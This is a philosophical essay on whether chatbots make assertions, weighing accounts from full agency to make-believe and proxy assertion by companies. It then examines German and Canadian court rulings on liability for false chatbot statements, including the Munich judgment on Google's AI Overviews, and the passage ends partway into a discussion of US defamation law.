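People who ask a chatbot for the capital of France will usually say that it told them the answer. Anyone who denies that chatbots make assertions has to explain why this is so natural to say. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) think it is natural because it is true. They defend the "Whole Hog Thesis", on which ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent that makes assertions, has beliefs and desires, and carries out plans. Other philosophers think that chatbots meet only some of the conditions for assertion, or that people can learn from a chatbot's outputs even though nobody has asserted them.

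### From answering questions to having a mind

Cappelen and Dever's argument has two premises. The first is an observation: ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. It also accepts corrections. If it names John McDowell as the author of *The Varieties of Reference* and a user points out that Gareth Evans wrote the book, it acknowledges the mistake and changes its answer. The second premise connects these abilities with others:

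- Whatever understands questions in English knows what English words mean.
- Whatever reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about that topic, and so has beliefs about it.
- Whatever answers questions performs speech acts, and speech acts are actions.
- Whatever acts has intentions, and so has goals.

If both premises are true, chatbots have most of what the belief and intention accounts of assertion require. Cappelen and Dever treat the connections as evidence, not as necessary truths, just as seeing Jones standing over a corpse with a knife is evidence that Jones is the murderer. An innocent person could be holding the knife, but that possibility alone is no reason to doubt Jones's guilt. They answer Searle's Chinese Room in the same way, arguing that it shows at most that something could behave like a speaker without understanding anything. A sceptic would still need a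 reason to think that chatbots are like that.

Someone might accept the first premise but reject the second, agreeing that Claude has answered a question about Spain's capital but denying that it knows the answer. Cappelen and Dever reply that teachers set tests to find out what students know, which makes sense only if correct answers are evidence of knowledge. Anyone who draws this inference about students but not about Claude needs to explain the difference.

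Cappelen and Dever reject the common argument that the difference is obvious because a chatbot is just autocomplete. They call this the "just an X" fallacy. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player, and a hundred-dollar bill is valuable even though it consists of dyed cotton and linen. Millière and Buckner's redescription fallacy is a version of the same mistake. Cappelen and Dever also respond to a more careful sceptic, who says that text prediction explains everything the system does. They argue that if "everything" includes understanding and answering, the sceptic has admitted that chatbots do these things, and if it doesn't, the sceptic has assumed that they don't.

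This last reply is too quick, because the sceptic could argue without assuming the conclusion. They could describe what needs explaining in neutral terms, as the fact that "Paris" appears after a question about the capital of France, and argue that text prediction is enough to explain it, without beliefs. That argument may still fail.

Cappelen and Dever's first premise is that ChatGPT answers questions. Because answering a question is normally a speech act, this premise seems to assume their conclusion that ChatGPT performs speech acts. They recognise the danger. A prosecutor can't offer the fact that Jones murdered Smith as evidence of Jones's guilt, and sightings of the Loch Ness monster can't be the starting point for convincing people who doubt it exists. They answer that no starting point would persuade everyone, and that most people accept theirs before they take up any theory.

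They also point out that nobody settles what a language is before finding out whether Nora speaks Mandarin. Mandarin speakers find out by talking to her for a while. But those speakers already know that Nora can speak and are only checking whether she speaks Mandarin, whereas people disagree about whether a chatbot speaks at all.

Cappelen and Dever also argue that people are extremely good at telling what has a mind. If pressed, they would put our accuracy at well over 99%, since hardly anyone mistakes a refrigerator for a thinker or a neighbour for a machine. Even ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, didn't fool people for long. A company vice-president who unknowingly typed to it lost patience after four replies. So many people who have used modern chatbots at length describe them as understanding and answering that Cappelen and Dever take this as strong evidence that the chatbots do.

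However, people built up this record when nearly everything that could hold a conversation was a person, so any cue that happened to accompany a mind would have served them well. Cappelen and Dever doubt that people rely on bodily appearance, because we readily credit very strange-looking fictional creatures with minds. If they are right, we probably rely on behaviour, and above all on talk. But developers train language models on an enormous amount of human talk, so talk is the cue a model would be most likely to reproduce, whether or not it had a mind.

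The word "answer" is also ambiguous. It can mean performing a speech act, or merely supplying a relevant and correct response. Anyone can observe that chatbots supply such responses, but the inference to intentions and goals requires that they perform speech acts. Cappelen and Dever argue that people use "answer" in the speech-act sense, based on how they react when challenged. Someone who says the refrigerator is angry today will quickly admit that only the ice machine is broken, whereas someone who says ChatGPT told them how to get from Heathrow to central London will stand by it and add details about the route. People also say that Simon and ChatGPT both answered a question, apparently using "answered" in the same sense for both.

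Talk about a satnav would pass the same tests. A driver asked whether her satnav really told her to turn left would say yes, and she might add that her brother told her the same thing. Few people would infer from this that the satnav has intentions. So the way people talk about chatbots fits the weaker sense of "answer" about as well as the stronger one. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) likewise observes that Cappelen and Dever take it as given that chatbot speech is meaningful, on the grounds that users do not normally question whether chatbots are communicating.

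Cappelen and Dever have a better case when they discuss mistakes. When someone asked ChatGPT 3.5 for the record for crossing the English Channel on foot, it said a Dave Yeates had walked across in about five hours and two minutes in 1975. Asked immediately afterwards whether anyone could walk across, it said no. A wrong answer is still an answer, even if this exchange looks more like babbling than misinformation. Children also invent things and contradict themselves, and no one concludes that they have no thoughts. Cappelen and Dever call the inference from poor performance to the absence of a mind the performance–existence fallacy.

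### How far debunking arguments reach

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines two ways sceptics try to explain away the appearance of a mind in language models. The first is to cite the models' failures. Similarly, a tutor who thinks a student understands arithmetic should reconsider if the student does no better than chance on other teachers' tests. The second is to argue that how a model works or came about already accounts for what it does.

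A system may have an ability and still do badly at a task for an unrelated reason. Models used to have trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", but they receive the word as a few tokens rather than as letters, so the problem was closer to poor eyesight than to poor reasoning. People make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two" without noticing that it should be Noah. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this with a riddle about a surgeon who can't operate on a boy "because he is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, and models gave it even in versions that said the mother had died. They conclude that such failures should lower our confidence that a model has an ability, but seldom settle whether it does.

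A sceptic might argue that when a model seems to assert something, successful text prediction fully explains the output, so there is no need to suppose that the model believes anything. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this argument works only if the explanation in terms of prediction competes with one in terms of belief, and is better. Often the two don't compete. For example, explaining what someone does by their neurons doesn't rule out explaining it by their reasons. Predicting the next word also covers many different tasks, some of which look like reasoning, such as completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is".

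Where the explanations compete, the sceptic's appeal to text prediction is simpler, but it would explain any output after the fact, so it doesn't help anyone predict what a model will get right. The hypothesis that a model can reason about other minds at least predicts that it will succeed on new tasks that require such reasoning.

Grzankowski and colleagues accept that debunking sometimes succeeds. If a chatbot describes feeling pain, the many such descriptions in its training text plausibly explain this completely, without supposing that it feels anything. Some of what makes a chatbot seem to assert things can be explained in the same way. Phrases like "I'm certain of that" and "I apologise for the mistake" are common in the training text, and human raters may have liked to see a model use them. A chatbot's competence is harder to explain away than its manner of speaking. For example, a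 model that only copied the style of a bug report would not find the error in a program that nobody has seen before.

They defend a "modest inflationism". On an undemanding theory of belief, such as Fodor's, a belief is an internal state with content and the right causal role, and a language model might well have such states. They are much more cautious about consciousness. They admit that the undemanding theory may be false of human belief, but think that a state meeting its conditions would still be a simple kind of mental state.

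A model with such states would have at least a modest version of what the belief account of assertion requires. It could still lack the vulnerability that matters to Almotahari and the interests that matter to Butlin and Viebahn. Almotahari, Butlin and Viebahn do not argue that a chatbot is "just" predicting text, so the objections that Grzankowski and colleagues raise to arguments of that kind do not apply to theirs.

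### Proto-assertion

Williams and Bayne think that both sides have a point. They give three reasons for taking seriously the claim that chatbots assert. First, informing people is arguably part of the purpose of some chatbot outputs. Second, chatbots seem to switch between speech acts, since they ask questions, give warnings, quote people and play parts. Researchers who worry about hallucination assume this, because they object to a falsehood that a chatbot presents as fact but not to the same sentence in a story that a user has requested. Third, unlike clocks or recorded announcements, chatbots largely behave as asserters should: they defend and explain what they have said, mostly avoid contradicting it immediately afterwards, and retract it when someone shows that it is unfounded.

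The objections to the view that chatbots assert concern understanding, beliefs and intentions, other minds, and norms. Williams and Bayne see a dilemma. Those who deny that chatbots assert should explain why they seem to, and those who say that they do should answer these objections.

One could answer them by adopting the less human-centred theory of assertion that Cappelen and Dever called for in *Making AI Intelligible*, but Williams and Bayne doubt that this will work. Somebody would have to develop the theory and show that it is better than the old ones, and Cappelen and Dever attempted neither in that book.

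Williams and Bayne base their own solution on how children learn to talk. When a parent asks "What did you do today?" and a toddler says "Zoo!", it is hard to say whether the toddler has asserted anything. The toddler seems to be doing what an older sibling does in asserting that they went to the zoo, but may not fully understand the word and has little idea of what the parent knows or expects. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel hold that nothing can be an assertion in part or to some degree. Williams and Bayne find it more plausible that children learn to assert gradually, as they learn to walk. A child who manages a few unsteady steps is neither a walker nor a non-walker. Similarly, they call a child who says "Zoo!" a proto-asserter, who has some of the features of an asserter or weak versions of them.

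They think that current chatbots are proto-asserters too, although not in the same way as toddlers:

| Feature of assertion | Toddlers | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the words | Partial, and often confused | Partial, and often better than a young child's |
| Beliefs and intentions | Perhaps something in between having them and lacking them | States that work somewhat like beliefs, and perhaps some that work like intentions |
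| Keeping track of other minds | Limited, with large changes before school age | Unreliable, but with some sensitivity to what the user needs to know |
| Following the norms | A rudimentary grasp | Behaviour that mostly conforms, including defending and withdrawing claims |
| Being open to sanction | They learn from correction but care little about their credibility | Some respond to correction, but losing credibility is not bad for them |

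Williams and Bayne support the entry on understanding by pointing out that some concepts depend mainly on knowing what follows from what. A system can learn a good deal about addition, infinity or genes this way without senses. It can even partly grasp the concept of red, since a blind person can too. For beliefs, they rely on experiments that look for signs of truth and falsehood inside a model.

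The evidence about intentions is weaker. Eric Todd and colleagues found internal states that correspond to tasks, such as naming a country's capital or translating into Spanish, and could start or interrupt a task by altering the corresponding state. Williams and Bayne think these states may guide action somewhat as intentions do. But a state that makes a model name a capital is very different from an intention to make somebody believe something. Williams and Bayne also rate models low at tracking other minds, but they rely on studies from 2023 and 2024, so that rating may no longer be right.

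A sceptic might worry that almost anything could count as a proto-asserter, since Butlin and Viebahn's self-calibrating thermometer meets the same two conditions on sanction as some chatbots. Williams and Bayne reply that the thermometer lacks nearly every other relevant ability, such as explaining its readings, switching to asking questions, or understanding what it displays. They expect that if engineers added these abilities one at a time, people would become less sure that it wasn't a proto-asserter.

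The category explains why people are torn over whether chatbots make assertions, and less torn about thermometers. It also replaces a yes-or-no question with several narrower ones, so researchers could find that a new model does better on one feature of assertion and no better on another.

But it doesn't show how close a chatbot is to asserting, because that depends on how much each feature matters. If assertion is the expression of belief, a system with belief-like states and no interests could be close to asserting. On Butlin and Viebahn's view, the same system lacks something essential, whatever other features it has. We can't weigh the features against one another without knowing which theory of assertion is right.

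The comparison with children also depends on the fact that children develop, and we can't assume the same of machines. We understand "proto-walker" partly because we know the child is learning to walk. Parents respond to "Zoo!" as though it were a full statement, and in time the child makes full statements. A chatbot may never acquire the features it would need to do so.

Calling a chatbot a proto-asserter also gives little guidance on whether to take its word. The label may fit both toddlers and chatbots, but parents usually check a toddler's report of a lion in the garden before acting on it, whereas a chatbot may know far more than its user about tax law. Williams and Bayne think their main contribution is the idea that the capacity for assertion comes in degrees. That idea is more secure than their claim about current chatbots, which they think depends on what further research finds.

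### Make-believe

Mallory uses Kendall Walton's account of make-believe to try to explain how people learn from chatbots, while keeping the theories on which chatbot outputs are meaningless. In Walton's account, props determine what the players should imagine. If the actor playing Brutus uses a banana as a dagger, the audience should imagine that Brutus has stabbed Caesar with a dagger, regardless of what the banana's grower intended. Walton also imagined cracks in a rock that happen to spell out the story of the three bears. A passer-by could enjoy the story while knowing that nobody wrote it.

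According to Mallory, a chatbot's text has no literal meaning, but it has meaning within a game of make-believe, where it is a prop like the banana or the cracks. A user who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and gets "Ouagadougou" should imagine that a character called Siri has said that Ouagadougou is the capital.

Mallory applies this to a story about ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's remarks into questions. His secretary had watched him write it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum thought people like her were deluded. But if she had believed the program was a person, she would presumably have worried about switching it off at night. She may have been no more deluded than someone who cries at a play, and simply have wanted privacy while she typed about personal matters.

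Make-believe can also teach people about the real world. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot has to imagine Italy as a boot, but learns where an actual town is. Mallory thinks people often use chatbots in this way. "Siri says the film is on at 8pm" is strictly false, because Siri can't say anything. But a listener can ignore the pretence about Siri and still come to believe that the film starts at eight.

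Whether this belief amounts to knowledge depends on how the prop got its properties. A Ouija board can also spell out "8pm", but nothing connects its letters with the cinema's timetable. On Mallory's account, users interpret a chatbot's text through make-believe and can learn from it if the system is reliable. Mallory does not offer a general theory of when to trust chatbots, because systems differ in their data and in how they process it.

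Williams and Bayne object that Mallory's view makes chatbots too much like calculators. It implies that neither has any real linguistic ability and that a chatbot is only a more convincing prop. Yet chatbots seem to resemble human speakers more than calculators do, in their abilities as well as their appearance. Williams and Bayne also find a tension in Mallory's comparison between chatbots and scientific models, which some philosophers treat as props in games of make-believe. If all scientific theories are fictions in this sense, calling chatbot assertion fictional no longer distinguishes it from real assertion.

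Mallory could accept the difference in ability but deny that it has anything to do with meaning. A flight simulator is much more like an aeroplane than a cardboard box is, but neither flies. This reply depends on the arguments that chatbot outputs are meaningless, which are weak when applied to plain sentences about Ouagadougou.

Cappelen and Dever doubt that users are pretending. People generally know when they are pretending and admit it when asked. Pretending also takes effort, so children's games end, but people treat a chatbot as answering for as long as they use it. Children can also decide that the broom they were using as a horse is now a dragon, but nobody decides that "Madrid is the capital of Spain" will count today as a question about Hitchcock films.

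If the last two points showed that language models make assertions, they would show that novels do too. Readers can follow a long novel without strain, and they aren't free to decide that Sherlock Holmes lives in Madrid. The first point is harder to answer. Readers would say that Holmes didn't really live in Baker Street, but many people would say that Claude really answered their question.

Mallory's argument also depends on users being either deluded on a vast scale or making believe. But a person can use a chatbot every day without having any view about whether it means what it says, just as people use money without a theory of what makes it valuable. And some chatbot outputs have no human audience. If one AI agent uses another's report to repair a program, the report has been useful although nobody imagined anything.

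### Reading a chatbot like a gauge

The useful report between two agents suggests dropping the make-believe and keeping only the reliability. On this reading, a chatbot is an instrument, and its output is evidence about the world, as the position of a gauge's needle is. Mallory quotes the philosopher Ernest Sosa, who describes an instrument's outputs as answers to people's questions. A person asks a calculator for the sum of two numbers by pressing its keys, and the calculator is reliable to the extent that it would tend to give the right sum. Mallory takes this to be make-believe too, but it need not be. A driver who sees "LOW FUEL" light up understands the words and stops for petrol without imagining that the car has spoken to her.

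A user gains knowledge from an instrument by relying on a dependable connection between its readings and the facts, and nobody has to vouch for those readings. When a friend says that the tank is nearly empty, the driver can rely on the friend's honesty and hold the friend to account if the claim is false. To rely on a gauge, she needs only some reason to think that it works, such as past experience or the manufacturer's reputation. If the gauge is wrong, she has been unlucky or careless, but she has not been let down in the way a friend could let her down.

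This view is simpler than fictionalism and fits how careful users treat chatbots, but it is hard to say what a chatbot measures. Leighton distinguishes gauges from symbols such as maps and sentences. A fuel gauge's needle moves with the petrol whether or not anyone is looking, but somebody has to revise a map of Pittsburgh when the city builds a new street. A language model that works from its training alone is more like the map, since it is connected to the streets of Pittsburgh only through what people once wrote.

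A gauge also measures only one quantity, so a driver who has tested it a few times knows roughly how far to trust it. A chatbot might correctly answer 99 in 100 questions about capital cities but only 60 in 100 about medieval road tolls, and sound equally confident on both. Someone who had tested it only on capitals would trust it far too much on tolls. To learn from a chatbot as one learns from an instrument, users need to know how reliable it is on the kind of question they are asking, and most have only a vague idea.

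Unlike a gauge, a chatbot can reply when a user asks "How do you know?" If the chatbot is an instrument, the reply is a second reading and not a defence of the first. It helps the user only if the model tends to give better explanations for true answers than for false ones. Williams and Bayne would say that treating chatbots as instruments leaves out what is distinctive about them. They make the same complaint about Freiman and Miller's category of "quasi-testimony", which covers machine outputs that resemble testimony and meet similar standards of accuracy. The category includes the date stamp on a digital photograph, so it doesn't distinguish a chatbot from a camera. But someone who only wants to know whether to believe an answer may not care about that difference.

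### Letting the answer depend on the theory

Leighton suggests that we stop asking whether chatbots really speak and instead ask how they take part in language. Leighton calls this proposal irenic pragmatism and models it on Arthur Fine's attitude to science. Fine noticed that philosophers who disagree about whether scientific theories describe reality still rely on the same successful theories, and he recommended leaving out what each side adds to them.

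Leighton thinks that theories of meaning also all recognise that people use language to coordinate, which involves responding to what others say, clearing up misunderstandings and accepting corrections. Chatbots can do these things. If a user asks what Paris is known for, gets an answer about the Louvre and says "I meant Paris, Texas", a chatbot can apologise and describe the Texan city's replica Eiffel Tower, which has a cowboy hat on top. Different theories add other requirements, such as Grice's intentions or a causal link between words and things. Leighton would bring these in only when a particular purpose needs them. Grice's intentions may help to explain deception, for example, but we don't need them to explain how the user and the chatbot sorted out which Paris the user meant.

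Whichever theory is used, Leighton holds that chatbots are sensitive to norms but not responsible to them. They adjust when someone points out a mistake, but they don't recognise their claims as their own commitments. A chatbot that has named Sydney as Australia's capital will accept the correction, then may repeat the mistake in a new conversation. A memory would let it retrieve the correction, but Leighton thinks retrieving a statement is different from recognising it as one's own commitment. People can treat a chatbot's outputs as commitments, but developers, deployers and users bear the responsibility.

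This means Leighton concedes less to chatbots than it first appears. If chatbots can't bear responsibility, they can't take on the burdens that Marsili's definition of assertion requires. By that definition, they take part in language without asserting anything.

Accepting Leighton's proposal would mean giving up the idea that "Does ChatGPT make assertions?" has one correct answer. Many of the philosophers in this dispute could not do that without abandoning their own views. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, for example, hold that meaning requires intentions, whatever the purpose, so anyone who treats that requirement as optional rejects their theory.

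It is also doubtful that Leighton's common ground is neutral, because it already favours those who, like Brandom, explain meaning through social practice. They think that responding, clarifying and correcting give words their content, so they can start there without giving up any part of their view. A follower of Grice can agree that all this happens in conversation but insist that it counts as communication only because of the intentions behind it.

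Having a definite purpose also doesn't always show which theory to use. Suppose a patient wants to know whether she may take a chatbot's word about a drug, as she would take a pharmacist's, or should treat its answer only as a reading from a fairly reliable instrument. Almotahari would tell her that a chatbot has no word to take, while Freiman and Miller see less difference between a machine's message and a person's. They disagree about the question she wants to settle, so telling her to choose the theory that suits her purpose wouldn't help her.

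## The view that the company behind the model makes the statement

On this view, a chatbot's answer is a real assertion, made by the company that offers the chatbot. A patient who can't take the chatbot's word about a drug might take the company's word instead. Philosophers call it proxy assertion when one party asserts something through words that another party or a machine produces. The view suits people who think chatbots lack beliefs, intentions or interests, since the people who run the company have all of these.

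### Speaking through a person or a machine

A company has to speak through somebody or something else. When a spokeswoman for a railway tells reporters that a line will reopen on Monday, the railway has asserted this, even if she privately doubts it. If the line stays shut, passengers will blame the railway. Similarly, when a recorded voice at the station announces that the 10.15 is running late, the railway has told the passengers so, although nobody thinks the loudspeaker has asserted anything.

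In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr discusses several philosophers who have applied this model to computers. Philip Nickel wrote in 2013 that responsibility for artificial speech lies with persons or companies, or with nobody, and that it is absurd to hold a computer accountable for an assertion. In 2022, Mitchell Green and Jan Michel argued that language-generating systems perform proxy speech acts on behalf of the engineers who designed them. Löhr also counts Butlin and Viebahn as proxy theorists, but quotes only their argument that chatbots aren't open to sanction. It is still possible that nobody asserts what a chatbot produces, and Nickel allows for this.

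This view is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a railway loudspeaker. Someone at the railway wrote "The 10.15 is running late", or at least a template with gaps for the train and the delay. Nobody needs to read each announcement first, because whoever wrote the template knows what kind of sentence it will produce and can connect it to equipment that records where the trains are. A railway spokeswoman who answers an unexpected question makes up a sentence that nobody else there has seen, but she understands it and presumably thinks it is true. A chatbot improvises as freely as she does, but no employee reads its sentences before the user does. When it tells someone that a bridge opened in 1932, it may be that nobody at the company has ever thought about that bridge.

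How much this matters depends on the account of assertion. A company can hardly express a belief about the bridge if nobody there has one. It may intend users to believe the chatbot's answers in general, but Grice's definition requires an intention about the particular claim. The view fits better with commitment accounts, because people often commit themselves to things whose details they don't know. Someone who signs a blank cheque has to pay whatever sum the holder writes in, and a company could similarly agree to stand behind whatever its chatbot tells customers about fares. But AI companies usually warn users that answers may be wrong, which seems closer to refusing that commitment.

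Users also influence what a chatbot produces. If a user coaxes a chatbot into writing that its maker is a criminal enterprise, it would be odd to say that the company has confessed. A defender of the proxy view therefore needs to limit which of the chatbot's sentences count as the company's statements, just as there are limits on what an employee can say in an employer's name.

### Löhr's responsibility gap

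Löhr thinks the proxy view works for purchases. If a customer asks Amazon's voice assistant Alexa for chocolate and receives socks, Amazon, not Alexa, owes the customer an apology. But this exchange doesn't have to involve speech acts, since the customer could have clicked a button on a website. Löhr objects to extending the proxy view to conversations with more sophisticated systems.

The argument starts from what speakers owe their listeners. If Anna tells Ben that the bank is open on Sundays, she is responsible to him for the claim being true and for having a good reason to make it. Ben can hold her to account in a way that the rest of the community normally can't. Löhr calls this responsibility "directed" and contrasts it with responsibility for a car crash, for which society at large can hold a driver to account.

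Löhr then imagines a future version of Alexa that adapts to its owner over about a year. The manual warns that it will make mistakes while it learns. One day it tells its owner that the sun is shining when it isn't. On another day the owner asks it to turn on the oven at six and comes home to cold food. Löhr thinks complaining to Amazon about either would be futile. Amazon sold a device that has to learn, the device works as described, and no engineer could have predicted or controlled the particular mistake. If the device kept failing long after it should have learned, Amazon would be liable, but for selling a defective product. The owner expects to hold somebody to account for the false statement but finds nobody suitable. Löhr calls this a speech act responsibility gap.

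Löhr argues that we must therefore either broaden our notion of responsibility to cover some chatbots or conclude that chatbots don't really speak. Löhr prefers the first option, because otherwise we would have no words for what a chatbot is doing when we say that it tells us when a film starts or promises to find a better recipe.

Amazon's lack of control may mean that it doesn't deserve blame for the remark about the sun, but it is doubtful that this also frees Amazon from standing behind the remark. People can commit themselves to things they neither control nor foresee, as an insurer does when it agrees to pay for flood damage. Whether Amazon stands behind the remark depends on what it has undertaken and what its customers may fairly expect. A restaurant, for example, can't refuse to replace the wrong dish on the grounds that the waiter is still learning. The excuse is even weaker if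 a chatbot's weights stay fixed after release, because the company could then have tested the same model that the customer is using.

One way out of the dilemma is to extend responsibility to chatbots, but Butlin and Viebahn point out that nothing a user does to a chatbot is bad for it. The other is to deny that chatbots speak, and we could still describe what they produce if we did. Drivers can say that a fuel gauge was wrong, and Mallory would treat talk of what Siri "says" as make-believe.

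In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia decided a case similar to Löhr's examples. Kanzlei Dr. Bahr's *Zivilgericht British-Columbia* reports that a chatbot on Air Canada's website falsely told a customer he could book at the regular price and apply for a discount afterwards. The tribunal understood Air Canada to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this suggestion and made the airline compensate the customer.

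The chatbot's false statement was addressed to the customer, so Air Canada owed something to him in particular. Löhr could reply that compensation is different from an explanation by whoever made the claim. The gap would then be narrower than it first seemed, because the customer had somebody to hold to account and lacked only someone who could tell him why they had thought the claim was true.

### The Munich judgment against Google

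In January 2026, someone searched Google for the name of a Munich publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggests to people who type the name. Above the links, Google displayed an AI Overview, an AI-generated summary of search results. It began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It then listed features of the alleged scam, such as subscription traps and unanswered letters, and included advice not to pay unjustified demands. A search six days later produced a similar text.

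The system had mixed up the publisher and its subsidiary with other businesses. The source it cited first was a warning on a law firm's website that didn't mention either of them. The two companies complained on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to the address they had used and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still produced much the same claims, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. On 28 May, the city's regional court, LG München I (2026), granted most of the interim injunction the companies had requested. Google risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

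German law allows the victim of such a statement to demand that whoever is responsible stop making it, even if the responsible party was not at fault. But it distinguishes between those who cause the harm directly and those who only contribute to it. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held in 2018 that a search engine operator merely helps people find what others have written, so it has to act only after receiving specific notice of an obvious violation. Much therefore depended on whether the overview was Google's own statement.

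#### Why the court called it Google's own statement

The court first considered the overview's wording. The overview answered the question with "Yes", summarised the results in new words and arranged them under headings that appeared in none of the sources, rather than just listing links or extracts. The court held that Google was responsible for the result because Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and only Google could influence the algorithms.

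The court gave more weight to the claims that the system had invented. None of the linked pages contained the claims that the publishers were connected with the other businesses or that they often changed their names, so the court concluded that Google had made these claims itself.

It also considered what would happen if Google had to remove only obvious violations. The publishers couldn't sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the claims. Google wouldn't have to withdraw a claim that only careful checking could show to be false, so the victims would have no adequate remedy.

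A victim's need for somebody to sue is a good reason to make Google liable, but it doesn't show that Google has said anything. The point about invented claims shows that the sources didn't make the statement. It doesn't follow that Google did unless somebody must have, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that nobody did. The court fills this gap by appealing to Google's control of the system, which is the main idea of the proxy view.

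Löhr thinks a company isn't responsible for particular outputs that it can't control or predict. LG München I looked instead at what Google could do about such outputs. Google could compare an overview with its source pages without contacting their owners, but it hadn't done so even after the publishers complained. The court left open whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains, so the judgment doesn't clearly make Google liable for a false overview that nobody has reported.

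#### The defence that users know to check

At the hearing, Google argued that sensible users know not to trust AI-generated information blindly and can follow the links to check it. The court replied that people remain liable for a false statement even if others could find out that it is false. In German press law, a newspaper can be liable for a front page that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside gives a fuller picture, because many people read only the front page. The court thought the overview was similar, since it was complete in itself and contained no warning that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check it.

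The court added that if everybody regarded the overviews as unreliable and checked every link, the overviews would lose much of the usefulness that Google claimed for them. This makes the defence awkward for any company that offers a chatbot as a source of information, because people use such a chatbot to avoid looking things up themselves, which the defence would require them to do.

Checking the links might not help much either. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis by the start-up Oumi for the *New York Times*. The overviews were correct 91% of the time, but the linked sources didn't support 56% of the correct answers. So a user who followed the links often couldn't have told a correct answer from an invented one.

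#### Facts, opinions and nobody's conviction

The court had to classify each claim as fact or opinion, because German law protects opinions much more strongly. It treated a claim as factual if evidence could show whether it was true. It interpreted each sentence as an unbiased and reasonable audience would understand it, regardless of what the speaker intended. This let the court interpret the overview without identifying anyone at Google who had meant something by it. By contrast, Hattiangadi and Schoubye interpret Sita's remark about the bat by her intention.

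| Claim about the publishers | Fact or opinion | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| They are known for scams or dubious practices | Opinion | Injunction, because the opinion rested on a false connection with other businesses |
| They have links with those businesses | Fact | Injunction, because a sworn statement denied any link and Google offered nothing against it |
| They lure customers into subscription traps | Opinion | Injunction, because customer reviews contained no facts to support it |
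| They bill people after phone calls that never took place | Fact | Injunction, because the cited article concerned somebody else |
| They demand payment twice, change names to avoid recognition, withhold paid content and ignore enquiries | Fact | Injunction, because Google didn't show that this was true |
| They work with a certain debt collector | Fact | No injunction, because the publishers didn't show that this was false |
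| They sell subscriptions in a dubious way and collect debts | At most the reader's own conclusion | No injunction, because the court found no such statement in either overview |

The two failed claims show how much the burden of proof matters. Google had to show that seriously damaging factual allegations were true. An allegation of working with a debt collector isn't damaging enough for this rule to apply, so the publishers had to show that it was false, and their sworn statement didn't mention it.

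The court's reason for rejecting the other claim is surprising, because the first overview, as reproduced in the judgment, ends by warning readers about a well-known scheme that sells subscriptions dubiously and collects debts. The court may have thought these words described the scheme rather than the publishers, but a reader would hardly notice the difference.

Calling some of the claims opinions also caused a difficulty. In German law, an opinion is marked by the speaker's personal relation to what they say. Yet LG München I observed that the opinion in the overview came mainly from an AI and expressed the result of an algorithm, not a person's conviction. If nobody had formed the opinion, it is unclear whose it was. The court could say that whether the words express an opinion depends only on how readers would understand them. It gave the opinion less protection because Google offers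 AI search mainly as a business and at most secondarily to take part in public debate. The court also weighed the false connection with other businesses heavily against the opinion.

Google no longer displayed the disputed texts by the time of the judgment, but the court still saw a risk of repetition. Google hadn't signed an undertaking with a penalty attached, and nobody could rule out that the algorithms would produce the same claims again. A person who withdraws a claim can decide not to repeat it, whereas Google has to find a way to stop its system from producing a particular sentence among the countless ones it could produce.

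Google told The Decoder that its overviews are designed to reflect information on the web and that the decision was not yet final. On 12 June, Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported the company's plan to appeal. Because the case concerns an interim injunction, this appeal can't reach the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court.

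### Other German decisions

The regional court in Hamburg had already issued an interim injunction in September 2025 over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok had published a false claim on X that taxpayers' money funds the campaign group Campact. According to heise online's *LG Hamburg*, xAI now has to make sure that Grok doesn't repeat it. As in Munich, the court granted temporary protection without a full trial.

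In the same month, the regional court in Frankfurt considered a surgeon's competition-law complaint about an AI Overview. The trade publication PPC Land reports that the court accepted in principle that a false overview could be unlawful, but dismissed the case because this one was not false.

On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected a company's defence that the chatbot on its website was a third party. The company offered cosmetic treatments and used the chatbot to answer questions and arrange appointments. *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) reports that the chatbot answered that the two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title neither doctor held. A consumer association sued. The dental news site ZWP online explains that a business that uses an AI channel to address patients is responsible for what it tells them, whether a person or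 a machine produces the words.

The Hamm case also shows that "the company behind the model" can be ambiguous. Google and xAI develop the systems that got them into trouble, whereas the Hamm court held a clinic responsible for the chatbot it offered its patients. Green and Michel suggest that a system speaks for the engineers who designed it, but that would give the wrong answer here. The patients were dealing with the clinic, and an engineer elsewhere has no reason to vouch for its doctors' qualifications.

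Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* describes these four decisions as converging, although they rest on different statutes. The evidence for this is still thin, since two of the decisions grant only interim protection and the claimant in Frankfurt lost. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) adds a decision that a Berlin court made days after the Munich judgment, and presents the two as part of an emerging debate. The Hamm case may produce the first authoritative answer, because the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the Hamm judgment as not final as of June 2026.

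### Warnings and malice in the United States

In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation has to prove "actual malice", which the Munich publishers did not have to do. Actual malice means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. When the defendant is a company, the claimant has to show that the people responsible for the statement had this state of mind, which is very difficult if nobody at the company has seen the sentence.

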